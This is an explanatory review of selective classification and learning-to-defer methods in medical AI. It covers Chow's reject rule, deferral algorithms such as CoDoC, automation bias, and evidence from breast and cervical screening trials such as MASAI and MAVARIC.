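# Selective classification in medical and legal AI: what deployments show about handing cases to people

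## How a classifier declines a case, and what that changes for the person who gets it

In selective classification, a machine-learning classifier decides only some of the cases it receives and passes the others on, usually to a person. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a mammogram normal or suspicious, or a document relevant or irrelevant to a lawsuit. An ordinary classifier picks a class for every input, even when its score barely favors one class over another. A selective classifier can also output "no decision", which engineers call the reject option.

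Hospitals, law firms and government offices have adopted the idea, or something close to it, mainly because experts' time is scarce. Most mammograms in a screening programme are normal, so a machine that reliably removed the obviously normal ones would leave radiologists with far fewer to read. A few terms recur in this work. The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to a person, and coverage is the share the system decides itself, so the two add up to 100%. The threshold (also called the "operating point" in medical papers) is the score at which the system switches between deciding and deferring. The handoff is the step at which a deferred case reaches a person, including what that person learns about the machine's part in it and how much time they have.

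### Chow's rule

The basic theory comes from work on machines that read cheques. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on recognising printed characters. Worn or smudged print made some characters ambiguous, and an unnoticed misread digit did more damage than one the machine set aside. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a machine should reject a character and leave it for a rescan or manual inspection.

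Put a cost on each outcome: $W_e$ for an error, $W_r$ for a rejection and $W_c$ for a correct answer, which is normally zero. If the likeliest class has probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)W_e + pW_c$ on average, while rejecting costs $W_r$. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever

$$p < 1 - t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

Under Chow's rule, a classifier declines a case when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. If an error costs 100, a manual check 20 and a correct answer nothing, then the highest acceptable probability of error is $t = 0.2$, and the machine should answer only when its best guess has a probability of at least 80%. With two classes, the rule becomes two cut-offs on a single score. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with the same $t$, in which scores above 0.8 are answered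 "positive", scores below 0.2 are answered "negative", and cases in between go to someone else. Scores of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the scores have to be accurate near the cut-offs but can be fairly rough elsewhere.

When a classifier declines cases, it also discards some answers that would have been right. Chow's 1970 paper shows that at any rejection threshold $t$, the slope of the error rate against the rejection rate is $-t$. So at $t = 0.2$, rejecting another 100 borderline cases removes about 20 errors and discards about 80 correct answers. At $t = 0.01$, the same 100 rejections remove one error and discard 99 correct answers. Avoiding each further error means discarding more correct answers, which largely explains why a cautious medical system may defer many cases that turn out to be ordinary.

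Errors in medicine also differ in severity, since missing a cancer is far worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test. The same rule applies whatever the losses are. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it in general form: the system declines whenever the expected loss of its answer is at least the loss $c$ from declining. Suppose the loss is 1,000 units for a miss, 20 for a false alarm and 1 for a human reading. The system should then clear a case alone only if the probability of disease is under 0.1%, declare disease alone only if it is over 95%, and send every case in between to a person.

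Nobody really knows these costs, though. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes this criticism of cost-based methods in general, and adds that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which no real system achieves. The rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are badly off, according to work by Fumera and colleagues cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). Designers commonly avoid specifying the costs in one of two ways. They can cap the share of cases the system may reject and minimise errors within that cap, or they can set a maximum error rate and have the system decide as many cases as it can without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the second approach the bounded-improvement model. Hospitals and regulators will probably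 find it easier to debate a tolerable error rate than the cost of a missed cancer.

### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, supplied the definitions that most later work uses. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The function $f$ is an ordinary classifier, and $g$ is a selection function, equal to 1 for a case the system decides and 0 for a case it rejects. Coverage is the average of $g$ over all cases, and selective risk is the average loss on the accepted ones:

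$$\Phi(f,g) = E[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}.$$

Here $X$ is the case, $Y$ is the true answer, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Dividing by coverage matters when comparing studies, because a system that decides 50 cases out of 100 and gets 2 wrong has a selective risk of 4%, but Chow's error rate, which counts errors against all cases, is 2%.

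The risk-coverage curve shows the lowest achievable risk at each level of coverage. At one end, the system decides every case and makes as few mistakes as an ordinary classifier can. At the other, it decides as many cases as it can without making any mistakes. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, a designer could use the curve to find the largest coverage possible with at most 2% error.

A buyer who asks for a system that never errs on the cases it keeps may get one that rejects every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised setting in which some rule available to the learner gets every case right. If there are finitely many candidate rules, a system can guarantee zero errors by rejecting every case on which the rules that fit its training data disagree, and the share it rejects shrinks as the data grow. But there are infinitely many linear classifiers, and for these El-Yaniv and Wiener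 constructed a distribution of cases on which any system that guarantees zero errors must reject everything. Real medical data are messier, because two images that look the same can belong to a sick patient and a healthy one.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many cases a classifier defers. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested several deferral methods on about 101,000 retinal photographs, some 3% of which showed glaucoma. They lowered the threshold in 200 small steps for the methods that defer on an uncertainty score. The models were overconfident, so most scores were close to zero, and a small step sometimes made the deferral rate jump, in some cases to 100%. A clinic that had planned its staffing around a 30% deferral rate could then have too few people to review the deferred cases.

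### Four designs

Deployed systems use confidence in four rather different ways, and people tend to discuss them as if they were one.

| Design | What the machine settles alone | What people do | Reject option in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full abstention | Confident cases of either class | Decide the uncertain middle | Yes |
| Rule-out | Cases it scores as clearly normal or low-risk | Decide everything else | Yes, one-sided |
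| Allocation of reading | Nothing | Judge every case, with fewer readers or less time for low scores | No |
| Confident-only alerts | Nothing | Judge every case, with a warning on some | No |

A system meets the test for the last column if it answers any case without a person judging it. Chow's character reader meets it, since nobody looked at the digits it accepted. So does a rule-out system that signs off normal chest X-rays. The one-sided option can also be used to act on violations instead of clearing normal cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes content moderation at Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out the easily detected violations and human moderators screen the rest.

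Systems that only allocate cases among radiologists do not meet this test. Many European breast-screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram and discuss it further if they disagree or either suspects cancer. An allocation system might send a low-scoring mammogram to one radiologist instead of two. That can save a lot of work, but the system's coverage is zero because a radiologist still reads every image. Alerts do not meet the test either. A safety-net alert, for example, appears only when a radiologist has judged a case normal but the system has rated it highly suspicious, and the radiologist can dismiss it. The research literature also uses "selective prediction" more broadly, to include tools that show advice only when it seems reliable and leave every decision to a person.

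In full abstention and rule-out, no person checks the cases the machine accepts, so selective risk directly measures harm. In the other two designs, a person still reviews the case, and a machine error causes harm only when that person looks less carefully or reviews the case alone. A good result from a trial of allocation is therefore weak evidence for letting the same software clear cases by itself.

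### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty whenever the classifier declines a case. This made sense for smudged digits, since a clerk could presumably read one digit about as well as another, but it makes less sense when the cases go to doctors, who are better at some than others.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under an ordinary reject option, the model passes these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient would be better off with the model's unreliable answer. The paper proposes learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule on the errors of both the model and the human, so that each case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. The human's loss on each case replaces the fixed penalty for rejecting it. The ordinary reject option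 is the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case.

Mozannar and Sontag derived the ideal rule when all errors cost the same. Write $M$ for the expert's answer. The system should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \le P(M=Y \mid x),$$

that is, when the expert's chance of being right on a case like this is at least as high as the model's. Take a case where the model's best guess has a 70% chance of being right and the doctor's 60%. The model should decide. In another case the figures are 90% and 95%, and the doctor should. Chow's rule with an 80% cut-off gets both of these backwards.

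The expert can also be another model. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) treats the same mathematics as a way for a small model to route hard inputs to a larger one. All the algorithms that learn the rule need information about how the expert performs, typically a record of past decisions. Relying on that record is fairly safe with a larger model, which will give much the same answers tomorrow, but a person's decisions may change. Madras and colleagues explicitly model the human decision-maker as a fixed function that the designer cannot change. A radiologist who gets only the cases the machine declines may not perform as they did in the training records. Whether they do is an empirical question, and how well the rule works depends heavily on the answer.

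### What happens to 10,000 cases

The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. A screening programme has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are diseased. Radiologists working alone catch 85 of the 100, a sensitivity of 85%. The programme then installs a rule-out system that clears 6,000 cases, including 2 that are diseased, and passes the other 4,000 to the radiologists.

On paper this is an excellent system. Its coverage is 60%, and it misses 2 diseased people among the 6,000 cases it clears, a selective risk of about 0.03%. Clearing 6,000 cases at random would have missed about 60 people, a selective risk of 1%. Even a useless system looks 99% accurate when disease is this rare, so it is more informative to check how many of the diseased people a system clears. The 4,000 cases left for human review include 98 diseased people, which raises the prevalence among them from 1% to 2.45%.

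How many does the team find?

| Human sensitivity on the deferred cases | Diseased people found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78 |
| 85% | 83 |
| 90% | 88 |
| Radiologists alone, no system (85%) | 85 |

The machine is the same in the first three rows. The radiologists need a sensitivity of 86.7% on the deferred cases to match the old total of 85.

That figure is easier to reach than it looks, because part of the gap may close without anyone reading differently. If the two people the machine missed were among the 15 that the radiologists would have missed anyway, then the 98 who remain include all 85 whom the radiologists would have caught, and the team still finds 85. If the radiologists would have caught both, the team finds 83. So if readers judge each image exactly as before, the team finds between 83 and 85. A rule-out system can't raise detection by itself, because it only removes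 cases. A total outside that range would mean that deferral had changed how well people read, for the better if the total were 88, for example, or for the worse if it were 78.

Radiologists with 60% fewer images might read the remaining ones better or worse. They have more time for each, unless management takes that time away, and may find it easier to keep searching when there is more to find. But the easy normal images are gone, every remaining image is at least a little odd, and a reader who has watched thousands of odd-looking images turn out healthy may need stronger signs before calling one suspicious. The message that comes with the case could matter too, because a doctor who has just been told that the AI is withholding its output is in a different situation from a doctor with no AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) points out that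 estimates of team performance often assume people will respond to an abstention exactly as they would with no AI.

### Automation bias

The best-known way for people to read worse is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, when one's own judgment would have been better. Aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later documented it in clinical decision support, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Mosier and colleagues formally define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software. The term covers omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine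 recommendation that is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with drug-safety alerts.

Omission errors are the bigger worry for most of the designs above, because the absence of an alert conveys so much in these systems. A radiologist who works with a safety-net alert may come to treat its absence as a second opinion. One who reads alone because the software scored the image as low-risk knows the software's assessment before looking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine marks a case as normal. It also reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. The first condition is difficult to avoid because reliability is also a goal of the design. Automation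 bias cannot affect the cases that a rule-out system clears, however, because no person looks at them.

The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, mentions automation bias by name. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be enabled to stay aware that they may rely on its answers without thinking or too heavily. Awareness is a modest requirement, and the wording fits a system that gives a wrong recommendation better than one that fails to raise an alert.

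Anyone evaluating such a system needs to know three things. The first is how many cases it defers in routine use, at the threshold its operators chose, because that determines how much it saves and how many cases nobody checks. The second is how the handoff works: who receives the deferred case, what they learn about the machine's score, and whether they have time to use that information. The third is whether people over-rely on the system, which requires a comparison with the same or similar people working without it.

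## Simulations on stored cases: what deferral was expected to achieve

Researchers first estimated what deferral could do for hospitals by simulating it on old cases. A screening programme's archive holds the images, the radiologists' decisions and, for many patients, a biopsy or later scan that shows whether they had the disease. The researchers run the AI on the images and choose a deferral rule. For each case, they use the AI's answer unless the rule defers the case, in which case they use the radiologist's recorded decision. They can then compare the sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly called healthy) of these combined answers with the radiologists' own.

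In symbols, let $a_i$ be the machine's answer on case $i$ and $m_i$ the radiologist's recorded answer, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 otherwise. The team's answer is

$$\hat y_i = (1-d_i)\,a_i + d_i\,m_i.$$

The problem is $m_i$, the answer the radiologist gave without any AI and with an ordinary mix of cases. Simulations assume that the same radiologist would give the same answer after a machine had declined the case, an assumption that Jabbour and colleagues tested on clinicians in 2025. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists among its limitations changes in expert behavior, which would need a different model.

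A simulated score is what a team would achieve if people kept reading exactly as before. This assumption matters a lot because most of the diseased people are among the deferred cases (98 of 100 in the earlier example). If deferral can only make people read worse, the score is an upper bound. But readers with more time for each image might beat it.

### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used about 1.2 million mammography exams from eight sites in the German national programme. Their AI gave each exam a score between 0 and 1. It classified exams below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and it referred those in between to a radiologist. They called this approach "decision referral".

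The researchers chose the thresholds on a separate set of exams. In the main configuration, the lower threshold was set at a sensitivity of 97%, so about 3 cancers in 100 fell below it. The upper threshold was set at a specificity of 98%, so about 2 healthy women in 100 scored above it. The hardest test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two sites that had contributed no training data, weighted to match the mix in real screening.

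| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal exams the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, clearing more exams | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, main configuration | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, clearing fewer exams | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI and a radiologist together did better on both measures than a radiologist alone, even though the AI alone did worse. This was possible because the system decided only the exams with extreme scores, on which it was more accurate than the radiologists. In the main configuration, it left roughly 35% of exams for a person to decide.

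Clearing exams can't raise detection, so the extra sensitivity must have come from the upper threshold. If the system wrongly cleared up to 3 cancers in 100 that the radiologist would have caught, it must have flagged between 2.6 and 5.6 in 100 that the radiologist had missed to finish 2.6 points ahead. The simulation counted every such flag as a detection. If radiologists dismissed half of them, the gain would be at most 1.3 points and could disappear.

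This is a real concern, because Leibig and colleagues proposed that a person still make every final decision. Radiologists would receive a prefilled normal report for each low-scoring exam, and a safety-net alert if they judged a high-scoring exam normal. The study therefore simulated full abstention but proposed a system much closer to alerts. As Leibig and colleagues argue, human oversight can only improve the results where a radiologist corrects a machine error. But a radiologist can also overrule the machine when it is right, and they acknowledge that their simulation left out such interactions.

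The archive also contained only cancers that screening had found. It left out those that both radiologists missed and that came to light between screening rounds. Double reading therefore had a sensitivity of 100% by construction, and the single radiologist's 87.2% is the share of the pair's detected cancers that one reader found. These data cannot show whether the AI would have caught the cancers that both readers missed or would have confidently cleared them.

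The upper threshold removed the most obvious cancers, so cancer was not concentrated among the referred exams the way it is under rule-out. Leibig and colleagues report about the same share of cancers among the referred exams as in the whole population. The radiologist would see cancer about as often as before, but would rarely see an obvious cancer or an obviously normal exam. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the later use of decision referral at German screening sites. The company Vara funded the 2022 simulation and employed several of its authors.

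### How CoDoC learns where to defer

Choosing thresholds by trial works poorly when the data include few cancers, because many pairs of thresholds then score equally well on the available cases and the designer has no good reason to prefer one. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues proposed a smoother method, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and published it in *Nature Medicine* the following year. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind. CoDoC is a form of learning to defer that leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product without access to its inner workings. It learns in five steps.

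1. Collect past cases that the diagnostic AI did not train on. Each one supplies the AI's score $z$, the clinician's opinion $M$ and the truth $Y$, usually from a biopsy. CoDoC doesn't need the images.
2. Fix the score $\theta$ above which the AI's own answer is "diseased", and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity.
3. Sort the cases into four groups by truth and clinician's opinion, and estimate how the scores are distributed in each. CoDoC replaces each case with a small hump and adds the humps together (kernel density estimation), so that one odd case can't move the result much.
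4. Calculate the advantage of deferring at each score.
5. Defer wherever the advantage is positive. The scores at which it crosses zero are the edges of the deferral region. A further set of cases determines how much smoothing to use.

The fourth step is simpler than it sounds. Below $\theta$ the AI would answer "healthy". Deferring there gains the diseased patients whom the clinician catches, and costs the healthy ones whom the clinician wrongly flags:

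$$A(z) = \lambda\, p(z, M{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) - (1-\lambda)\, p(z, M{=}1 \mid Y{=}0), \qquad z < \theta.$$

When a score is above $\theta$, the AI would answer "diseased", so deferring to the clinician avoids an error when the clinician clears a healthy patient and adds one when the clinician misses a diseased patient. Typically the AI decides cases with very low or very high scores, and the clinician decides the rest.

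The largest test used screening records of 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading had a sensitivity of only 67.6%, because that count includes cancers that nobody saw at screening. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, one setting raised sensitivity to 71.0%. Another raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. False positives fell by 25% according to the abstract, but by about 20% when calculated from those two specificities. The rule also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every individual reader in the test, although it had not been tuned on any of their answers.

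In an American dataset of 7,074 exams, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, left sensitivity at 96.7% and removed 53% of the readings. The test included only about 30 cancers, so one cancer moves sensitivity by more than three points. Smoothing helped most on this dataset, which had few cancers to learn from. On the larger datasets, an ordinary threshold search did almost exactly as well.

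The most useful result, from tuberculosis screening, was partly negative. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, with readings from three radiologists and scores from five commercial AI systems. For three of the systems, deferring between about 26% and 34% of cases raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone. Deferral did not help the two most accurate systems. To test whether CoDoC's design was the reason, the team allowed it up to ten separate deferral regions and trained it on the same cases they used to test it. Even then it barely improved on the two best systems, so no rule based only on those systems' scores could have helped much with these radiologists' readings.

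Simulation is most convincing when it shows that deferral fails. If deferral fails on stored cases, where clinicians can't get bored or be swayed by a machine, a hospital has little reason to try it on patients. A positive result needs more evidence. Dvijotham and colleagues note that they assumed clinicians and the AI read each case independently, and that AI advice can bias clinicians without their noticing. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), a post for a general audience, describes the research as "purely theoretical".

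Deferral also works best when people and machines find different cases difficult, but sometimes they struggle with the same ones. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues found that a hybrid reading strategy cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing call-back or cancer detection rates. But Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about.

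### Real readings with and without AI help

Most archives record only doctors' unaided judgments, but Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays, includes radiologists' readings both with and without AI assistance. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used it to test a rule that leaves each decision to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist, or a radiologist who has seen the AI's output. The rule is meant to offer the third option, called guidance, only where it helps.

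Different groups of up to ten radiologists had read each image, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers into a composite reader for 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. The three options were almost equally accurate on their own, at 92.3% for the guided reader, 92.0% for the AI and 91.9% for the unaided reader. The three-way rule reached 97.5% and sent 38.2% of cases to a person. The ordinary two-way rule, which chose between the AI and the unaided reader, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

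That is a surprisingly large improvement. A version of the rule that was given only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%. That version can only assign each finding to one of the three options, so how well each option performed must have varied enormously from one finding to another. The two-way rule could use the same information but gained nothing, which Sun and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning that it learned chance patterns in a small dataset. The dataset had only 324 images, so it would be wise to wait for a replication. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger datasets, where the three-way rule reached 98.8% and 96.9%, against 95.0% and 95.3% for the two-way rule. However, they had to simulate the AI-assisted readings because those datasets contained none.

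Even Collab-CXR only partly removes the fixed-human assumption. Its stored readings show how radiologists respond to AI output, but not how they respond when a system offers its output on some cases and withholds it on others.

### Confidence scores that pick the wrong cases

A deferral rule can also fail before any person is involved, by deferring the wrong cases. In their glaucoma study, Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when an uncertainty score is high. They measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on diseased and healthy eyes) on the images the model kept. If a method defers the right images, balanced accuracy should rise as the method defers more.

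Both learned methods improved at first as they deferred more cases, then began to get worse, one at a deferral rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%. The second had learned to defer mostly eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. A clinic might not mind that, since it resembles rule-out, but accuracy fell on the images the method kept. Three of the uncertainty methods improved as they deferred more, while a fourth, MC dropout, got steadily worse.

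Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the images or added noise to imitate how images differ in a new clinic. On noisy images, one learned method consistently deferred cases it would have got right. The most reliable method was SWAG, which compares the answers of many slightly different versions of the same network. But on real photographs from a camera not included in the training data, every model classified so badly that measuring deferral was pointless. The results therefore support uncertainty scores over learned deferral under mild, artificial changes, but provide little evidence about a real change of equipment. The study also included no human readings, so it can't show how any of the methods would affect a team.

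*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports a more worrying result from intensive care. Its models were trained to detect 25 conditions from patients' electronic records and chest X-rays. They were evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The main model's average AUROC was 0.739 when it decided every case. When it deferred uncertain cases, its AUROC on the cases it kept was 0.705, averaged over the range of deferral thresholds. Part of the fall came from extreme thresholds, which left very few patients with the condition, but performance often stagnated or declined at moderate thresholds too.

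Average calibration error, the usual check, would not have revealed this problem. It measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and it was only 2.08 points overall but 49.2 points among patients who had the condition. Most patients do not have any given condition, so the low error among them hid the high error among those who do. Deferral also tended to improve results less, or to worsen them, for conditions with larger errors among the ill patients.

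Some of that 49-point gap would exist even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose the model gives 100 similar patients a 10% risk, and 10 of them do have the condition. The probabilities are exactly right, but if the model has to answer yes or no, it answers no for all 100 and is confidently wrong about those 10. A rule that defers only when the probability is near 50% keeps all 100 cases, so no doctor looks at the 10 patients who are ill. Better calibration would not help them, but a rule that treated a miss as much worse than a false alarm would, because it would defer at a far lower risk. Lechuga López and colleagues tried giving rare positive cases more weight in training, which raised the main model's average from 0.705 to 0.764, but the gains varied widely between conditions and few were statistically significant.

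### Readers who get tired

Two papers from 2026 drop part of the fixed-human assumption by letting the expert's accuracy change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists that supports doing this. Their specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, a drop of 11 points, which is far larger than most of the gains above.

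Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, made accuracy depend on how many cases the expert has already handled. The simulated expert warms up, reaches a peak and then declines along an S-shaped curve. On images of colon tissue, for example, accuracy started between 80% and 90%, peaked above 90% and could fall to between 60% and 70%. Each deferred case adds one to the workload $\rho$, and cases that the AI decides add nothing:

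$$\rho_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \rho_t + 1 & \text{if a person decides case } t \\ \rho_t & \text{if the AI decides it.} \end{cases}$$

Deferring a case now therefore makes the expert worse at later ones, so a good rule has to save the expert for the cases that need one. Zhang and colleagues trained such a rule by reinforcement learning, with limits on how many cases it could defer. It was more accurate than the existing methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets. But it had a considerable advantage, because the test experts' fatigue followed the same family of curves as the training experts'. The experts' mistakes were also random, while real people make more mistakes on hard images.

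Mou and colleagues made less specific assumptions about the pattern of decline. Their rule is Mozannar and Sontag's, except that the expert's chance of being right can change over time. One version estimates that chance partly from whether the expert's recent answers were correct. On CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, this version raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, and a simpler version with a separate rule for each time step reached 0.837. Mou and colleagues simulated the experts from a study of how radiology residents tire over a working week, and exaggerated the decline so that differences between methods would show up. The improvement is evidence that the method works, but not an estimate of what a hospital would gain.

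Mou and colleagues also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday photographs, in their original order. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than under the ordinary rule, though with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. In the simulated version of this test, withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system gets it only on cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

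In both papers, accuracy depends on the time or the number of cases read. Neither models an expert who reads a case differently because a machine has passed it on.

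## Trials in cancer screening: fewer human readings, and what happened to detection

In a trial, people read new cases under the new arrangement, so the results include any effect the machine has on how they read. Three large trials in cancer screening tested ways to reduce human reading. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a person still read every exam. A British trial of cervical screening let the machine clear about a fifth of the slides on its own, and a Spanish breast-screening trial let it clear almost two-thirds of the exams.

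### MASAI: one radiologist instead of two

Kristina Lång of Lund University led the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each exam that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score and, on exams scoring 8 or more, marks on the suspicious areas.

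A radiologist still read every image, so MASAI tested how to allocate radiologists' attention and provides no direct evidence about abstention. Because every exam keeps one of the usual two readings, such a scheme can save at most half of them. MASAI saved 44.2%, which implies that about 12% of exams went to two radiologists. However, the software came close to deciding for women in the highest 1% of risk. They were called back unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026).

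Cancer detection did not fall with fewer human readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

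A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the readers missed, so the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening exam and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. MASAI was a noninferiority trial, which means it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a preset margin of 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its target because the upper limit was below 1.20. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

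Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, while sensitivity was higher with AI. Gommers and colleagues' percentages imply the following counts.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | about 420 | about 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so the AI group's total was 65 higher. Two randomly chosen groups of equal size should have about the same number of cancers. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and finding those early may well help the woman. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating a woman for one of these harms her without benefit. Such overdiagnosis raises sensitivity as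 the trial calculated it, because each of these cancers adds to the number found without adding to the number missed. If each group had 355 cancers that would surface within two years, the AI group's 82 interval cancers would mean a sensitivity of about 77%.

An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is only partly reassuring, since overdiagnosed cancers would probably also be small and confined to the breast. More encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. The next screening round could help settle the matter. It should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI caught cancers earlier that radiologists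 would otherwise have found in that round.

### MAVARIC: slides marked "no further review"

Machines were clearing medical samples long before deep learning. In cervical screening, laboratory staff called cytoscreeners searched slides under a microscope for abnormal cells. Between 2006 and 2009, a laboratory in Manchester tested two machines that scanned each slide and showed the cytoscreener the fields of view most likely to contain such cells. One machine showed 10 fields and the other 22. If the cytoscreener saw nothing suspicious in those fields, nobody searched the whole slide. One of the machines, the FocalPoint, also labelled up to a quarter of slides "no further review", so a laboratory could file them as normal without reading them.

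*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reported on 72,837 women. For 48,271 of them, staff read the same slide both manually and with a machine's help, and the worse of the two results determined the woman's care. The main outcome was CIN2+, which means cancer or a precancerous change serious enough to treat. Manual reading led to 660 of these diagnoses and assisted reading to 608, so assisted reading was about 8% less sensitive.

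The rule-out, which worked without human readers, did much better. Of 20,882 slides that the team could analyse, the FocalPoint marked 4,569 (22%) "no further review". These contained 10 of the 321 cases of CIN2+, whereas a random 22% would have contained about 70. Among slides from routine screening, they contained only 2 of 222 cases. Kitchener and colleagues advised against assisted reading but thought that "no further review" deserved further consideration.

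To find out why assisted reading missed cases, the team went back to 61 slides on which only manual reading had led to the diagnosis. On 46, the abnormal cells were in fields the cytoscreener had seen. On the other 15, the machine had failed to show the cytoscreener the abnormal cells, and it had marked six of those slides "no further review".

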